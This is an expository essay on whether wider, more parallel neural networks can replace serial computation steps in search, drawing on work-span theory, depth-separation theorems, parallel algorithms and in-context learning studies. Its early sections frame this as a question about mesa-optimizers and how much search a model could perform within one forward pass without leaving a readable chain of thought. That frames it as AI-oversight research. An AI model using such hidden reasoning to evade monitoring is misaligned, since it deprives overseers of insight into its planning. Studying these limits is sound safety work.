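# Whether network width and parallelism can substitute for serial search steps

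## Width, depth and search in a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. A layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The units in a layer do not depend on each other's results, so a chip can compute them all at the same time. The layers must run in order because each one takes the previous layer's output as its input. An engineer with more computing power can make a network wider, with more units in each layer, or deeper, with more layers.

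Depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, and width is how much the network computes in parallel in one step. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that research on scaling still commonly reports model size and amount of computation as single figures, as if width and depth were interchangeable. They may be for some tasks, but the difference ought to matter most in search, because a search on an ordinary computer is a long series of steps, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

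### One forward pass

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a table to convert each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer takes one vector per position in the text and outputs an updated vector of the same size. Within a layer, attention first computes a relevance score between each position and every earlier position, then mixes in the earlier positions' contents in proportion to the scores. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately by expanding its vector to several times its size, applying a non-linear function and shrinking it again. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. One run from input to next token is called a forward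 pass.

The number of layers is fixed before training starts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, tested one model with 28 layers and another with 64. The smaller model applies the same 28 layers to "2 + 2" and to a chess position. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a highly parallel architecture can carry out rich fixed computations but cannot give a harder input more sequential steps within a pass. Attention does not remove this limit. Position 50 can use what a layer computed at position 49, but only from the next layer onwards, so information within a pass moves only towards the output.

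When a transformer generates text, each sampled token joins the input and the network runs again from layer 1, so information from later layers can reach earlier ones. If the tokens spell out intermediate results, the model is using a chain of thought (CoT). *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes CoT as the only way for a transformer to get information from later layers to earlier ones. A thousand tokens of reasoning in a 28-layer model allow a chain of computation up to 28,000 layers long. However, one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector that produced it held thousands of numbers.

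### What counts as search

A search generates candidates (moves, plans, possible proofs), evaluates them against some criterion and chooses among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Producing good results is not enough to make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap is excellent at keeping water in, but its designer did the search that found its shape.

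A trained network that fits the definition is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The number of serial steps in a forward pass matters because it limits how much search the network can do without writing any of it down where a person could read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network of limited depth to struggle with much planning inside a single pass. They base this on conjectures from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, rather than on experiments with networks. They also allow that a network could do a great deal of parallel work within the pass, and how much of a search that work can cover is an open question.

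### Work and span

Computer scientists worked out how to calculate parallel speed-up in the 1970s. A computation can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for every operation and an arrow from each operation to the ones that need its result. The lecture notes *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) define the work as the number of dots and the span as the length of the longest path along the arrows. A single processor takes time equal to the work, and unlimited processors can reduce that time only to the span, because the operations on the longest path must still run one after another.

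The same problem can have algorithms with very different spans. For example, checking whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones takes about a thousand updates in a row if the algorithm keeps a running tally. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can instead compute the parity of pairs of bits in its first layer, combine pairs into groups of four in the second, and so on. This takes log₂ n layers for n bits, or ten layers for 1,024 bits, and the total work hardly changes. Claims that a search needs many serial steps should therefore be treated with suspicion, since they may be true only of a particular algorithm.

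How much does a limited number of processors achieve? The standard bound goes back to 1974, when Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved it as a lemma on the way to another result. In its common, slightly looser form it reads:

time on p processors ≤ work/p + span

Lecture slides from MIT (2024) give a short proof for any schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready. All p processors can be busy in at most work/p steps before the work runs out. In every other step, the machine runs every operation that is ready, which shortens the longest remaining path by one, so there can be at most span such steps. The total is therefore at most work/p + span steps. Westrick adds that no schedule can take less time than the larger of work/p and span, so this bound is never more than twice the best possible time, and the speed-up over one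 processor can never exceed work divided by span. Brent's model ignores the time it takes to move data, which is considerable on real hardware.

Theorists who study networks usually describe them as circuits. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires. Its size is the number of gates and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output, so size and depth correspond to work and span for a machine whose wiring is fixed in advance. A trained network is very nearly a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the count by hand for a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

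- The first hidden layer multiplies (1 step) and applies its non-linear function (1 step).
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers in pairs (2) and applies the function (1).
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2).

The total is 9 steps. Widening both hidden layers from 4 units to 4,096 turns each two-step addition into a twelve-step one and raises the total to 29. Since a thousandfold increase in width adds twenty small steps, treating a layer as one step whatever its width does little harm.

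Circuits also help describe what CoT adds. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a 2024 theorem by Li and colleagues that, with T steps of CoT, a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit of T gates, regardless of the circuit's depth. A model that can write enough tokens can therefore evaluate the circuit serially, using about one token per gate.

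### A tree of 1,093 nodes

Suppose a puzzle offers three moves in every position and ends after six moves. The search tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 nodes. A single processor visits them one at a time. A machine that can process 729 positions at once starts at the root, opens three positions in the first round and nine in the second, and reaches all 729 endpoints in the sixth.

Processing the 1,092 nodes below the root in six rounds is a 182-fold speed-up. This is well short of 729-fold because most of the 729 processors are idle until the last round, including 726 of them in the first. A machine with 100 processors needs only fifteen rounds, within the limit of 16.9 from Brent's bound. It takes one round for each of the first four levels, three for the level of 243 nodes and eight for the level of 729. Comparing the 729 scores in pairs to choose the best endpoint takes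 another ten rounds.

Each extra level of the tree adds only one round to the opening phase but triples the width needed to keep to one round per level. At twenty levels, the required width would be about 3.5 billion.

The saving from width shrinks as the judgement guiding the search improves, because fewer branches need exploring. Suppose a quick check in each position rules out two of the three moves. A single processor using the check looks at three positions per level, or 18 in all, and three processors finish in six rounds. The machine 729 wide also takes six rounds, so its advantage over a single processor falls from 182-fold to threefold, and nearly all of its computation is wasted.

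The saving also requires that no choice depend on an earlier result. In the plain tree, the moves from a position are known as soon as the position is. In many other searches, a failed attempt rules out options elsewhere and determines what to try next. If every visit depended on the one before, the 1,092 visits would form a single chain. Span would equal work, and a million processors would finish no sooner than one. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle many blanks can be filled independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others, even where the total computation is the same. The example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it, since a wide machine could in principle guess every blank at once. With nine candidates for each of 50 blanks, that would mean checking about 5 × 10⁴⁷ boards.

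### Five things called width

"Width" can refer to at least five quantities in a language model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these models in terms of work and depth, and gives most of these quantities a separate symbol.

- The size of the vector that one layer passes to the next. It limits how much the network can hold at each position, and it is what "width" means wherever no other kind is named.
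- The number of attention heads, which are separate attention operations running side by side in a layer. In the usual layout the heads divide the vector among them: 32 heads on a vector of 4,096 numbers get 128 each, and doubling the heads halves the share.
- The number of units in the feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model a layer has many such blocks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for any one token, so the width it stores is much larger than the width it uses.
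- The number of token positions. The network processes the positions of its input in parallel, and a longer input gives it more places to compute. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that this increases computational width without adding any sequential capacity.
- The number of separate samples. A model can answer the same prompt a hundred times over, and something outside the model then has to pick an answer. Within each sample the tokens still come one after another, and Besta and colleagues identify this sequential decoding as what dominates the running time of the model that generates the answers.

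Network width and the number of independent samples are poor substitutes for one another. Heads and feed-forward units can pool their results at the end of every layer, so candidates that share a vector could in principle be compared partway through a search. Independent samples share no information until they finish. A hundred samples can cover a hundred branches, but a refutation found in one sample can't be used to rule out a line in another while they are running.

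### Three possible answers

Replacing serial steps might take relatively little width, as in the odd-or-even question, where reorganising the work reduces a thousand steps to ten. The width required might instead grow exponentially, multiplying with each step saved, as in the puzzle tree. Or it might depend on the search, with some kinds reducible to a few wide steps and others not.

Complexity theory leans towards the last of these for problems in general. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input size and a depth that grows no faster than a power of its logarithm. They call all other problems inherently serial. It is widely believed that some problems with fast ordinary algorithms are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. They also attach two conditions that matter a good deal in practice.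 The classification concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most of the instances that come up, and an approximate answer may be available in parallel where the exact one is not.

A lookup table is the extreme case of replacing depth with width. It stores the correct answer to every possible input, so any search becomes a single step of finding the entry and reading it off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the table from two-input gates at a depth of n for n inputs, which is still shallow. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the input, and a useful measure of depth has to exclude circuits this large, or every function would count as shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the size of the circuit to be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a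 fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates. They say that such a generous limit is safe because complexity theorists doubt there is any good general way to reduce depth by adding a modest amount of width. At one gate per entry, a table within that limit can handle inputs of at most 86 bits, or about five tokens of text.

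## What a shallower network must pay in width

Shallow networks are more flexible than lookup tables, and they do not always need exponential size. Around 1989 several researchers proved that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Depth-separation theorems address how many units are needed. Each gives a function that a deep network can compute with relatively few units, but that any network below some depth needs vastly more units to approximate closely.

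The theorems in this section concern plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention and take a fixed list of numbers as input. Their units mostly use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. Depth includes the output layer, so a network of depth 2 has one hidden layer.

### Folding a line twenty times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave what is probably the simplest proof. It starts from the tent map, whose graph on the interval from 0 to 1 rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Three ReLU units are enough to build it, two in one layer and one in the next:

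t(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½))

A second copy of the same three units can take this output as its input. As x moves from 0 to ½, the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x moves from ½ to 1, the first output falls back to 0, and the second copy produces another tent. The graph now has two teeth and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2^k pieces. For k = 20, a network with 40 layers and 60 units produces 1,048,576 pieces.

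A ReLU network with L layers of width m computes a function with at most (2m)^L linear pieces. Adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b, because every bend in the sum comes from a bend in one of the two. Feeding one into the other can give as many as a × b, because each piece of the inner function can pass through every piece of the outer one. Each unit sums at most m functions from the layer below, which multiplies the number of pieces by at most m. Its ReLU then at most doubles the number by cutting pieces where they cross zero, so each layer multiplies it by at most 2m.

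A network with too few pieces cannot even approximate the sawtooth. Telgarsky spaces 2^k points evenly along the line and labels them 0 and 1 in alternation, which the sawtooth matches perfectly. A function with p pieces crosses the value ½ at most 2p − 1 times, so it splits the line into at most 2p stretches and assigns one label to each. It mislabels at least a third of the points in any stretch with three or more. The overall error rate is therefore at least 1/3 − 4p/(3 × 2^k).

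For k = 20, an error rate below one in six requires more than 131,072 pieces. By the formula (2m)^L, that takes more than 181 units per layer at depth 2 and more than 9 at depth 4. But the formula overestimates how many pieces the shallow network can produce, because it treats a first-layer unit as adding up m functions, when such a unit receives only the number x and has two pieces. Correcting for this lowers the limit to 2(2m)^(L−1) pieces and raises the required widths to more than 32,768 at depth 2 and more than 20 at depth 4. For k = 40, these widths are about 34 billion and 2,048, while the deep network needs 120 units.

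The drop from 34 billion to 2,048 comes from only two extra layers because the formula has the number of layers in the exponent and the number of units in the base. Width also helps, since one hidden layer of 128 units can produce 128 pieces, equivalent to seven folds, and three such layers are enough for all twenty folds. Doubling the width adds one fold per layer, whereas doubling the depth doubles the number of folds. By the same arithmetic, a plain network with 28 hidden layers of 4,096 units can fold a line 336 times. Counting pieces can therefore rule out a task for a network of that size only if the task needs more than 336 folds.

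*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to networks with other kinds of unit, including those that take the maximum of their inputs. For every k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the theorem compares a network of 16,008 layers with networks of at most 20, so it does not establish whether 21 layers are any better than 20.

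### A gap from a single extra layer

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found an exponential gap in the width required between depth 2 and depth 3. Their function takes a point in d-dimensional space, and its value depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin, oscillating as that distance grows.

A network of depth 3 can approximate the target with a width that grows polynomially in the dimension d, roughly as d^4.75. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate, a weighted sum turns these into the squared distance, and the second hidden layer uses that distance to produce the oscillation. In a network of depth 2, each hidden unit varies along only one direction. The target oscillates equally in every direction, and the number of units needed to cover those directions grows exponentially with d.

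Eldan and Shamir make this precise with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. The waves in one unit's output all lie along a line through the origin, and the input distribution thickens that line into a tube. Far from the origin, w tubes cover only about w × e^(−d) of all directions. A good part of the target's waves lie that far out, spread evenly over all directions, so a depth-2 network's error stays above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. The proof covers nearly every kind of unit in use and allows weights of any size, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so the width required for a particular d can't be calculated from it.

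For a decade, nobody proved an exponential gap in width between two fixed depths when the shallower network had depth 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026), an August preprint, claims such a gap between depths k and k + 1 for every k ≥ 2. It uses a function of d inputs that a network of depth k + 1 can compute exactly with a width at most proportional to d⁴. Any network of depth k with a width up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. For d = 50 and k = 10, that width is about 1.25 trillion.

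The construction starts with a single tent function and adds one hidden layer at a time. Each new layer makes 2^d copies of the previous function and places each copy in its own tiny cube, near a corner of a larger d-dimensional cube. A ReLU unit in the first layer bends along a flat surface and is linear on either side of it. Safran shifts the tiny cubes slightly so that no flat surface can pass through more than d of them. A first layer of w units can therefore bend inside at most wd of the 2^d copies.

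On all the other copies, the first layer is linear and can merge with the second. The network there is one layer shallower but still has to match the previous function. Each repetition of the argument removes one layer and one round of copying, until a linear function has to match a tent.

To keep the cubes clear of one another's flat surfaces, Safran shrinks them by a factor exponential in d³, and d³ is 125,000 when d = 50. Stretching the space again to give the function gentle slopes puts all the inputs exponentially far from the origin. In this construction, at least one of the distance, the steepness and the required accuracy must be extreme. Telgarsky's sawtooth also has an extreme scale, since its slope is 2^k.

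Safran also proves a gap between depths 4 and 3 for a much better-behaved function on an ordinary cube, with slopes of at most 2√d. A depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to compute this function exactly. The proof does not rule out that a much smaller depth-3 network could approximate it well.

### The barrier from threshold circuits

How hard it is to prove such gaps depends on what a single unit can do. For example, Håstad proved in 1986 that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need exponential size to tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. But Eldan and Shamir point out that a network with one hidden layer can do this with about one unit per bit. The first unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. Adding the outputs with alternating plus and minus signs gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for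 an even one.

Units of this kind, which output 1 when a weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, make up a threshold circuit. Limits on these circuits are extremely hard to prove. Nobody has shown that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3 are weaker than those of any larger fixed depth. From depth 4 upwards, the natural-proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich (1997) is a further obstacle. Most known proof techniques cannot establish limits on a class of circuits that can generate convincing pseudorandomness, and depth-4 threshold circuits probably can.

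Vardi and Shamir (2020) connect this problem to neural networks in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*. They convert any network of fixed depth k, however large its weights, into a network of depth 3k + 3 with small weights, provided the original network approximates a function of moderate size. The new network rounds its input to a grid, writes the result in binary, and carries out the old network's arithmetic on the bits. Nearly all of its layers form a threshold circuit.

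Suppose someone proved that a function is easy at some fixed depth but hard at a smaller depth k ≥ 4. Then no polynomial-size circuit of depth k − 2 could be equivalent to the threshold circuit inside the converted network, because it would yield the small depth-k network that the proof rules out. A proof for k = 5 would therefore settle the open question about depth-3 circuits, and a proof for k ≥ 6 would have to overcome the natural-proofs barrier.

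The conversion requires nearly all inputs to lie inside a box whose size grows no faster than a power of d. Safran's inputs all lie outside any such box once d is large, so the 2026 theorem can be true without settling anything about circuits. Safran says this explicitly and calls a version with inputs at a moderate scale a major open problem.

Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, extended the barrier to comparisons, like Telgarsky's, with networks whose depth grows with the input. They call a function benign if its slopes are at most polynomial in d and an algorithm can compute it in exponential time. Proving that polynomial-size networks of depth 4 cannot approximate even one benign function would settle another old question about circuits, namely whether four layers are enough for everything computable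 in exponential time. Hardly any complexity theorist believes they are, but nobody has ruled it out.

Vardi and Shamir's barrier matters for search because it also holds when the inputs are points on a grid, and the input to a search is usually a short list of symbols, such as a chess position or a set of Sudoku clues. Because the proofs are missing, anyone who says a particular search needs many layers is relying on a conjecture, or on a restriction to some type of network or algorithm. Their absence is not evidence that shallow networks can search well.

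### Replacing width with depth

In 2017 Lu and colleagues asked the converse question of whether some wide networks have no narrow equivalent unless the narrow one is exponentially deep. For wide networks with one hidden layer, the answer is no. If the wide network has d inputs and m hidden units, a narrow network can compute those units one after another. Each of its layers passes on the d inputs, computes one unit and adds the previous unit's result to a running total. This takes about m layers, each only slightly wider than d.

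When the target network has several hidden layers, the narrow network also has to store intermediate results, so this simple method no longer works. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that a network with width proportional to d can still approximate any target network on d inputs, however wide, and needs only about a linear factor more parameters than the target.

Replacing width with depth is easier than the reverse, for the same reason that parallel computing distinguishes work, the total number of operations, from span, the longest chain of dependent steps. Operations that could run in parallel can always run one after another, but shortening a chain of dependent steps requires a different algorithm with a shorter chain. For the sawtooth, counting its linear pieces proves that no small shallow network can compute it, but there is no such proof for most interesting functions.

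In theory, depth is more powerful than width, but engineers often prefer width because a narrow network of a hundred thousand layers would leave most of a chip's processors idle.

### How typical are the hard functions?

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, says that results like Telgarsky's and Eldan and Shamir's provide "solid theoretical justification for the use of deep architectures". This is fair as a claim about what networks can represent, but few practical tasks need a function as sensitive to its input as Telgarsky's sawtooth. With k = 20, moving the input by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1.

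More ordinary functions need less depth. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, show that for natural classes of polynomials in n variables, the number of units required grows exponentially with n for one hidden layer but only linearly for deep networks. They also give evidence that with k hidden layers the number grows exponentially with n^(1/k). Ignoring constants, 64 variables would take 2⁶⁴ units with one hidden layer, 2⁸ with two and 2⁴ with three. Almost all of the saving comes from the first few added layers, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

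For smooth functions, the number of weights a shallow network needs depends on the accuracy required. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) summarizes a result by Safran and Shamir for smooth functions with enough curvature. To reach an error of ε, a network of fixed depth needs a number of weights at least proportional to 1/ε, while one whose depth can grow needs only a power of log(1/ε). For an error of one per cent, the fixed-depth bound is on the order of a hundred weights, which is no obstacle, but for one part in a billion it is on the order of a billion.

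### What training can find

A network that could represent a function is of little use if training never finds the right weights. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) examines this problem using fractals. They start with a simple shape, replace it with r smaller copies of itself, and repeat this n times. The network has to tell points inside the resulting set from points outside it.

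A deep network of width 5dr and depth 2n + 1 can fold the r copies on top of one another, one level at a time. If it handles s levels at once, its depth falls by a factor of about s and its width grows to 5dr^s. Each additional level handled at once multiplies the width, as in the puzzle tree. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove a lower bound on the width that is exponential in s, so no other shallow network can avoid exponential growth.

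They then study training by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. The result depends on where the negative examples lie. If they all sit in the finest gaps of the fractal, a randomly initialized network almost certainly has no bends inside the small intervals around those gaps. The network is therefore linear on each interval, so the contributions of the positive and negative examples there cancel out and the gradient is zero. Training ends with an error rate of one half, the same as guessing, although the network is deep enough to represent the set perfectly.

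Their experiments also include cases where depth helped. They trained networks of various depths and widths on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional fractal with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, a wide enough network of depth 5 came close to zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones while using fewer parameters. As the negative examples shifted towards the finest level, the accuracy of the best depth-5 networks fell sharply. One of the other fractals, the Sierpinski triangle, showed no such effect once the networks were wide enough.

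Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, gradient descent cannot train a deep network to do better than chance on a task if shallow networks cannot do better than chance on it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. At each step, gradient descent changes a weight according to how well the weight's effect on the output correlates with the target. Near a standard random starting point, that effect is a fairly smooth function of the input, and a wide enough depth-3 network can approximate any such function. If no depth-3 network correlates with the target, no weight's effect does either, so the gradient is close to zero everywhere near that starting point. Telgarsky's sawtooth is one of the paper's examples.

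The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs, whereas real training estimates them from small batches of examples. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that with batches of one example, networks can in principle learn anything that an efficient learning algorithm can. Their proof also treats the number of inputs as fixed and does not formally cover ReLU units. The theorem is therefore a strong reason for doubt about the extreme separations, but it does not prove that ordinary training must fail on them.

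The same doubt seems to apply to Safran's functions. Always answering ½ gives a mean squared error of 1/12, and by Safran's bound, a polynomial-width network that is one layer too shallow can improve on this only by an exponentially small amount. From depth 4 upwards, the conjecture would therefore imply that gradient descent fails on these functions at any depth, although the 2021 theorem does not formally apply because the number of inputs varies.

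Malach and colleagues' argument does not apply to Eldan and Shamir's function because, as they note, depth-2 networks seem able to approximate it roughly. They leave open whether deeper networks can learn it accurately. According to Safran, later work has found gaps between depths 2 and 3 for functions that deeper networks can learn. The best evidence that depth matters for trained networks therefore comes from functions that a shallow network gets partly right.

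Many searches probably belong in this group. Counting the pieces on a chessboard predicts the winner better than chance, and a deeper search improves the prediction. A network too shallow for that search would probably produce a rougher judgement that is wrong more often in complicated positions. The closest counterpart to the sawtooth is a search without such clues, like finding the one key that opens a well-made cipher. For that kind of search, the learnability results suggest that extra layers would not help much either, at least when training uses only final answers. Training on written-out intermediate steps gives the network an easier target at each step, and these results do not rule out learning a long search that way.

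## Which searches can be done in fewer, wider steps

Depth-separation theorems show that some chains of steps can't be replaced by fewer, wider steps without a large increase in total computation. But for several common kinds of search, parallel algorithms get the same answer through a much shorter chain. The number of extra operations they need varies greatly from one kind of search to another.

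### Following a path in leaps

Many searches test whether a path leads from one node to another in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In each round, the standard method, breadth-first search, follows every edge out of the frontier, the set of nodes reached but not yet expanded. This already uses width, since a network can hold the whole frontier in one vector, but finding a path of 64 edges still takes 64 rounds.

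Repeated matrix squaring takes only six squarings to find every pair of nodes connected by a path of at most 64 edges. Let A be a matrix with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge leads from the row's node to the column's. Adding the identity matrix I, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, lets a path stay at the same node for a step. Multiplying I + A by itself checks every possible halfway node for each pair, so the product has a non-zero entry for every pair at most two edges apart. Squaring the result covers four edges, then eight, and the sixth squaring covers 64. Transformers can implement the same doubling with attention.

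The shorter chain takes far more total work. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, breadth-first search checks each edge at most once, so the whole search takes about 3,000 operations. Squaring the matrix once by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, so six squarings take two million times as much work as breadth-first search. Most of this work is wasted, because the final matrix covers all million pairs of nodes when the question was about one pair.

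Doubling takes much less work if every node has exactly one outgoing edge. A list can then hold each node's successor, and each round replaces every entry with the successor's successor. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, following 64 links this way takes six rounds of 1,000 look-ups.

### Searching a sorted list

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list of n entries with about log₂ n comparisons, halving the list each time. With p processors, a search can compare the target with p evenly spaced entries at once and keep one of the p + 1 segments they divide the list into. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) gives the number of rounds as log(n + 1)/log(p + 1). For 1,048,575 items, that is 20 rounds with one processor and two rounds with 1,023, though the total number of comparisons rises from 20 to 2,046.

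No method that reads only p entries per round can do better in the worst case. Whichever entries the processors read, the target may lie in the longest remaining segment, which contains at least about 1/(p + 1) of the list. The speed-up is therefore only log₂(p + 1), or tenfold for 1,023 processors. Snir concludes that searching "does not admit an efficient parallel solution".

Even this gain largely disappears if processors can't read the same memory cell at the same time. At the end of each round, one processor has located the segment that holds the target, and sending that result to all the others takes about log₂ p more steps. Neural networks avoid this problem because every unit in a layer can read the same output from the previous layer.

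Merging benefits far more from width. Kruskal's *Searching, merging, and sorting in parallel computation* (1983) gives a way to merge two sorted lists of n items with n processors in about 1.893 log₂ log₂ n + 4 rounds of comparisons. That is about 12 rounds for lists of a million items, where a single processor may need two million comparisons. *Tight comparison bounds on the complexity of parallel sorting* shows that sorting n items with p processors, where p is at least n, takes on the order of log n/log(1 + p/n) rounds. Extra processors again reduce the number of rounds only logarithmically, although one round is sufficient when there are enough processors to compare every pair of items.

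Parallel processors save fewer steps when a search can guess well where its target is. If the values in a list are spread evenly, a search can estimate the target's position, as a reader does when opening a dictionary near the back to find a word beginning with T. Each guess typically cuts a range of N entries to about √N, so a single processor needs about log₂ log₂ N steps, or four or five for a million entries. *Parallel processing can be harmful* proves that P processors can save only about log₂ log₂ P of these steps. A procedure that uses parallel processing only in its last round comes within a constant of this limit. With a thousand processors and a million entries, one guess narrows the range to about a thousand entries, and one parallel round checks them all. This makes the search only about twice as fast as with a single processor, whereas a thousand processors make binary search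 ten times faster.

### Gradient steps and Newton steps

Fitting a model to data is also a search, through a continuous space of possible weights. In linear regression, the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, and fitting it means finding the weights that give the smallest squared error. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the best weights by a constant factor, which might be 0.9 in the slowest direction.

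Newton's method also uses the curvature of the error, which a d × d matrix S describes. It needs the inverse of S, which can be found by starting with an estimate M and repeatedly replacing it with 2M − MSM. When S and M are single numbers s and m, the estimate m of 1/s has an error of e = 1 − sm, and the next estimate has an error of e². Starting from an error of 0.9, seven iterations reduce it to 0.9¹²⁸, or about one part in 700,000. Multiplying the error by 0.9 at each step would take about 128 steps.

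In linear regression, k Newton iterations produce exactly the same weights as 2^k gradient steps from matching starting points. Every gradient step applies the same linear operation to the remaining error, and a Newton iteration squares that operation, just as matrix squaring does with the edges of a graph. A Newton iteration takes two sequential matrix products, or about 2d³ multiplications, while a gradient step takes about d². For d = 20, seven Newton iterations replace 128 sequential products with 14 but roughly double the work, from 51,200 multiplications to 112,000.

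This exchange depends on the error being quadratic. With other kinds of error, the curvature changes from place to place, so there is no fixed operation to square. Newton's method still squares the error once it is close to a solution, but it may take many steps to get close.

Small transformers appear to learn methods of this kind. Given a prompt that lists example inputs and outputs, a trained transformer can often predict the output for a new input without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that each layer performs one gradient step, which would limit a twelve-layer model to twelve steps.

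Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found much faster progress per layer in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a GPT-2-style model on regression problems, fitted a separate read-out to each layer to get its prediction, and compared these predictions with successive iterations of gradient descent and Newton's method. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The model also handled data whose curvature differed greatly between directions, which slows gradient descent badly but hardly affects Newton's method.

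Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k layers plus a constant number of extra layers, using vectors whose size is proportional to d. The trained model probably did not learn this construction, because each of its layers seems to complete three iterations and the construction completes only one per layer. Comparing predictions shows how fast the model converges but does not identify the arithmetic inside its layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates a method that uses curvature.

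The two accounts differ less than they seem to. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits von Oswald and colleagues with showing that transformers can learn iterative curvature corrections as well as plain gradient steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a method between these two, which rescales directions before each step to even out the curvature.

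Other papers report methods that use only gradients. For logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer and whose error is not quadratic, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes transformers as taking gradient steps of a standardized length. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) first trains a transformer to reproduce gradient descent step by step in its chain of thought, then trains it with only the correct weights as a target. It reports that the model learns the heavy-ball method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps. If the steepest curvature is κ times the shallowest, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, and momentum can reduce this to about √κ without any extra width.

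Researchers dispute whether large language models do any of this. According to Fu and colleagues, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that real language models do not learn from their prompts by gradient descent. The regression results are still good evidence that training can find a short chain when the problem has one, but they come from small models trained only for that task.

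### Game trees

Programs for games like chess avoid most of the search through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that its first move is worth 5 points against the best replies. If one reply to the second move limits its value to 3, the program can reject the second move without examining any other replies. If each position has b moves, the tree has an even number of levels d, and the program always examines the best move first, it needs to evaluate only 2b^(d/2) − 1 endpoints. That is 53 of the 729 endpoints in a tree with three moves per position and six levels. With 35 moves per position, a common estimate for chess, six levels take 85,749 evaluations instead of 1.8 billion.

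Pruning needs results in a particular order, because the program must know one move's value before it can use it to rule out others. Evaluating all 729 endpoints at once takes only one round, but requires almost fourteen times as many evaluations as the pruned search. One compromise is to search the first move in each position alone and then the others in parallel. If the best move always comes first, this takes 15 rounds of evaluation on eight processors and still examines only 53 endpoints.

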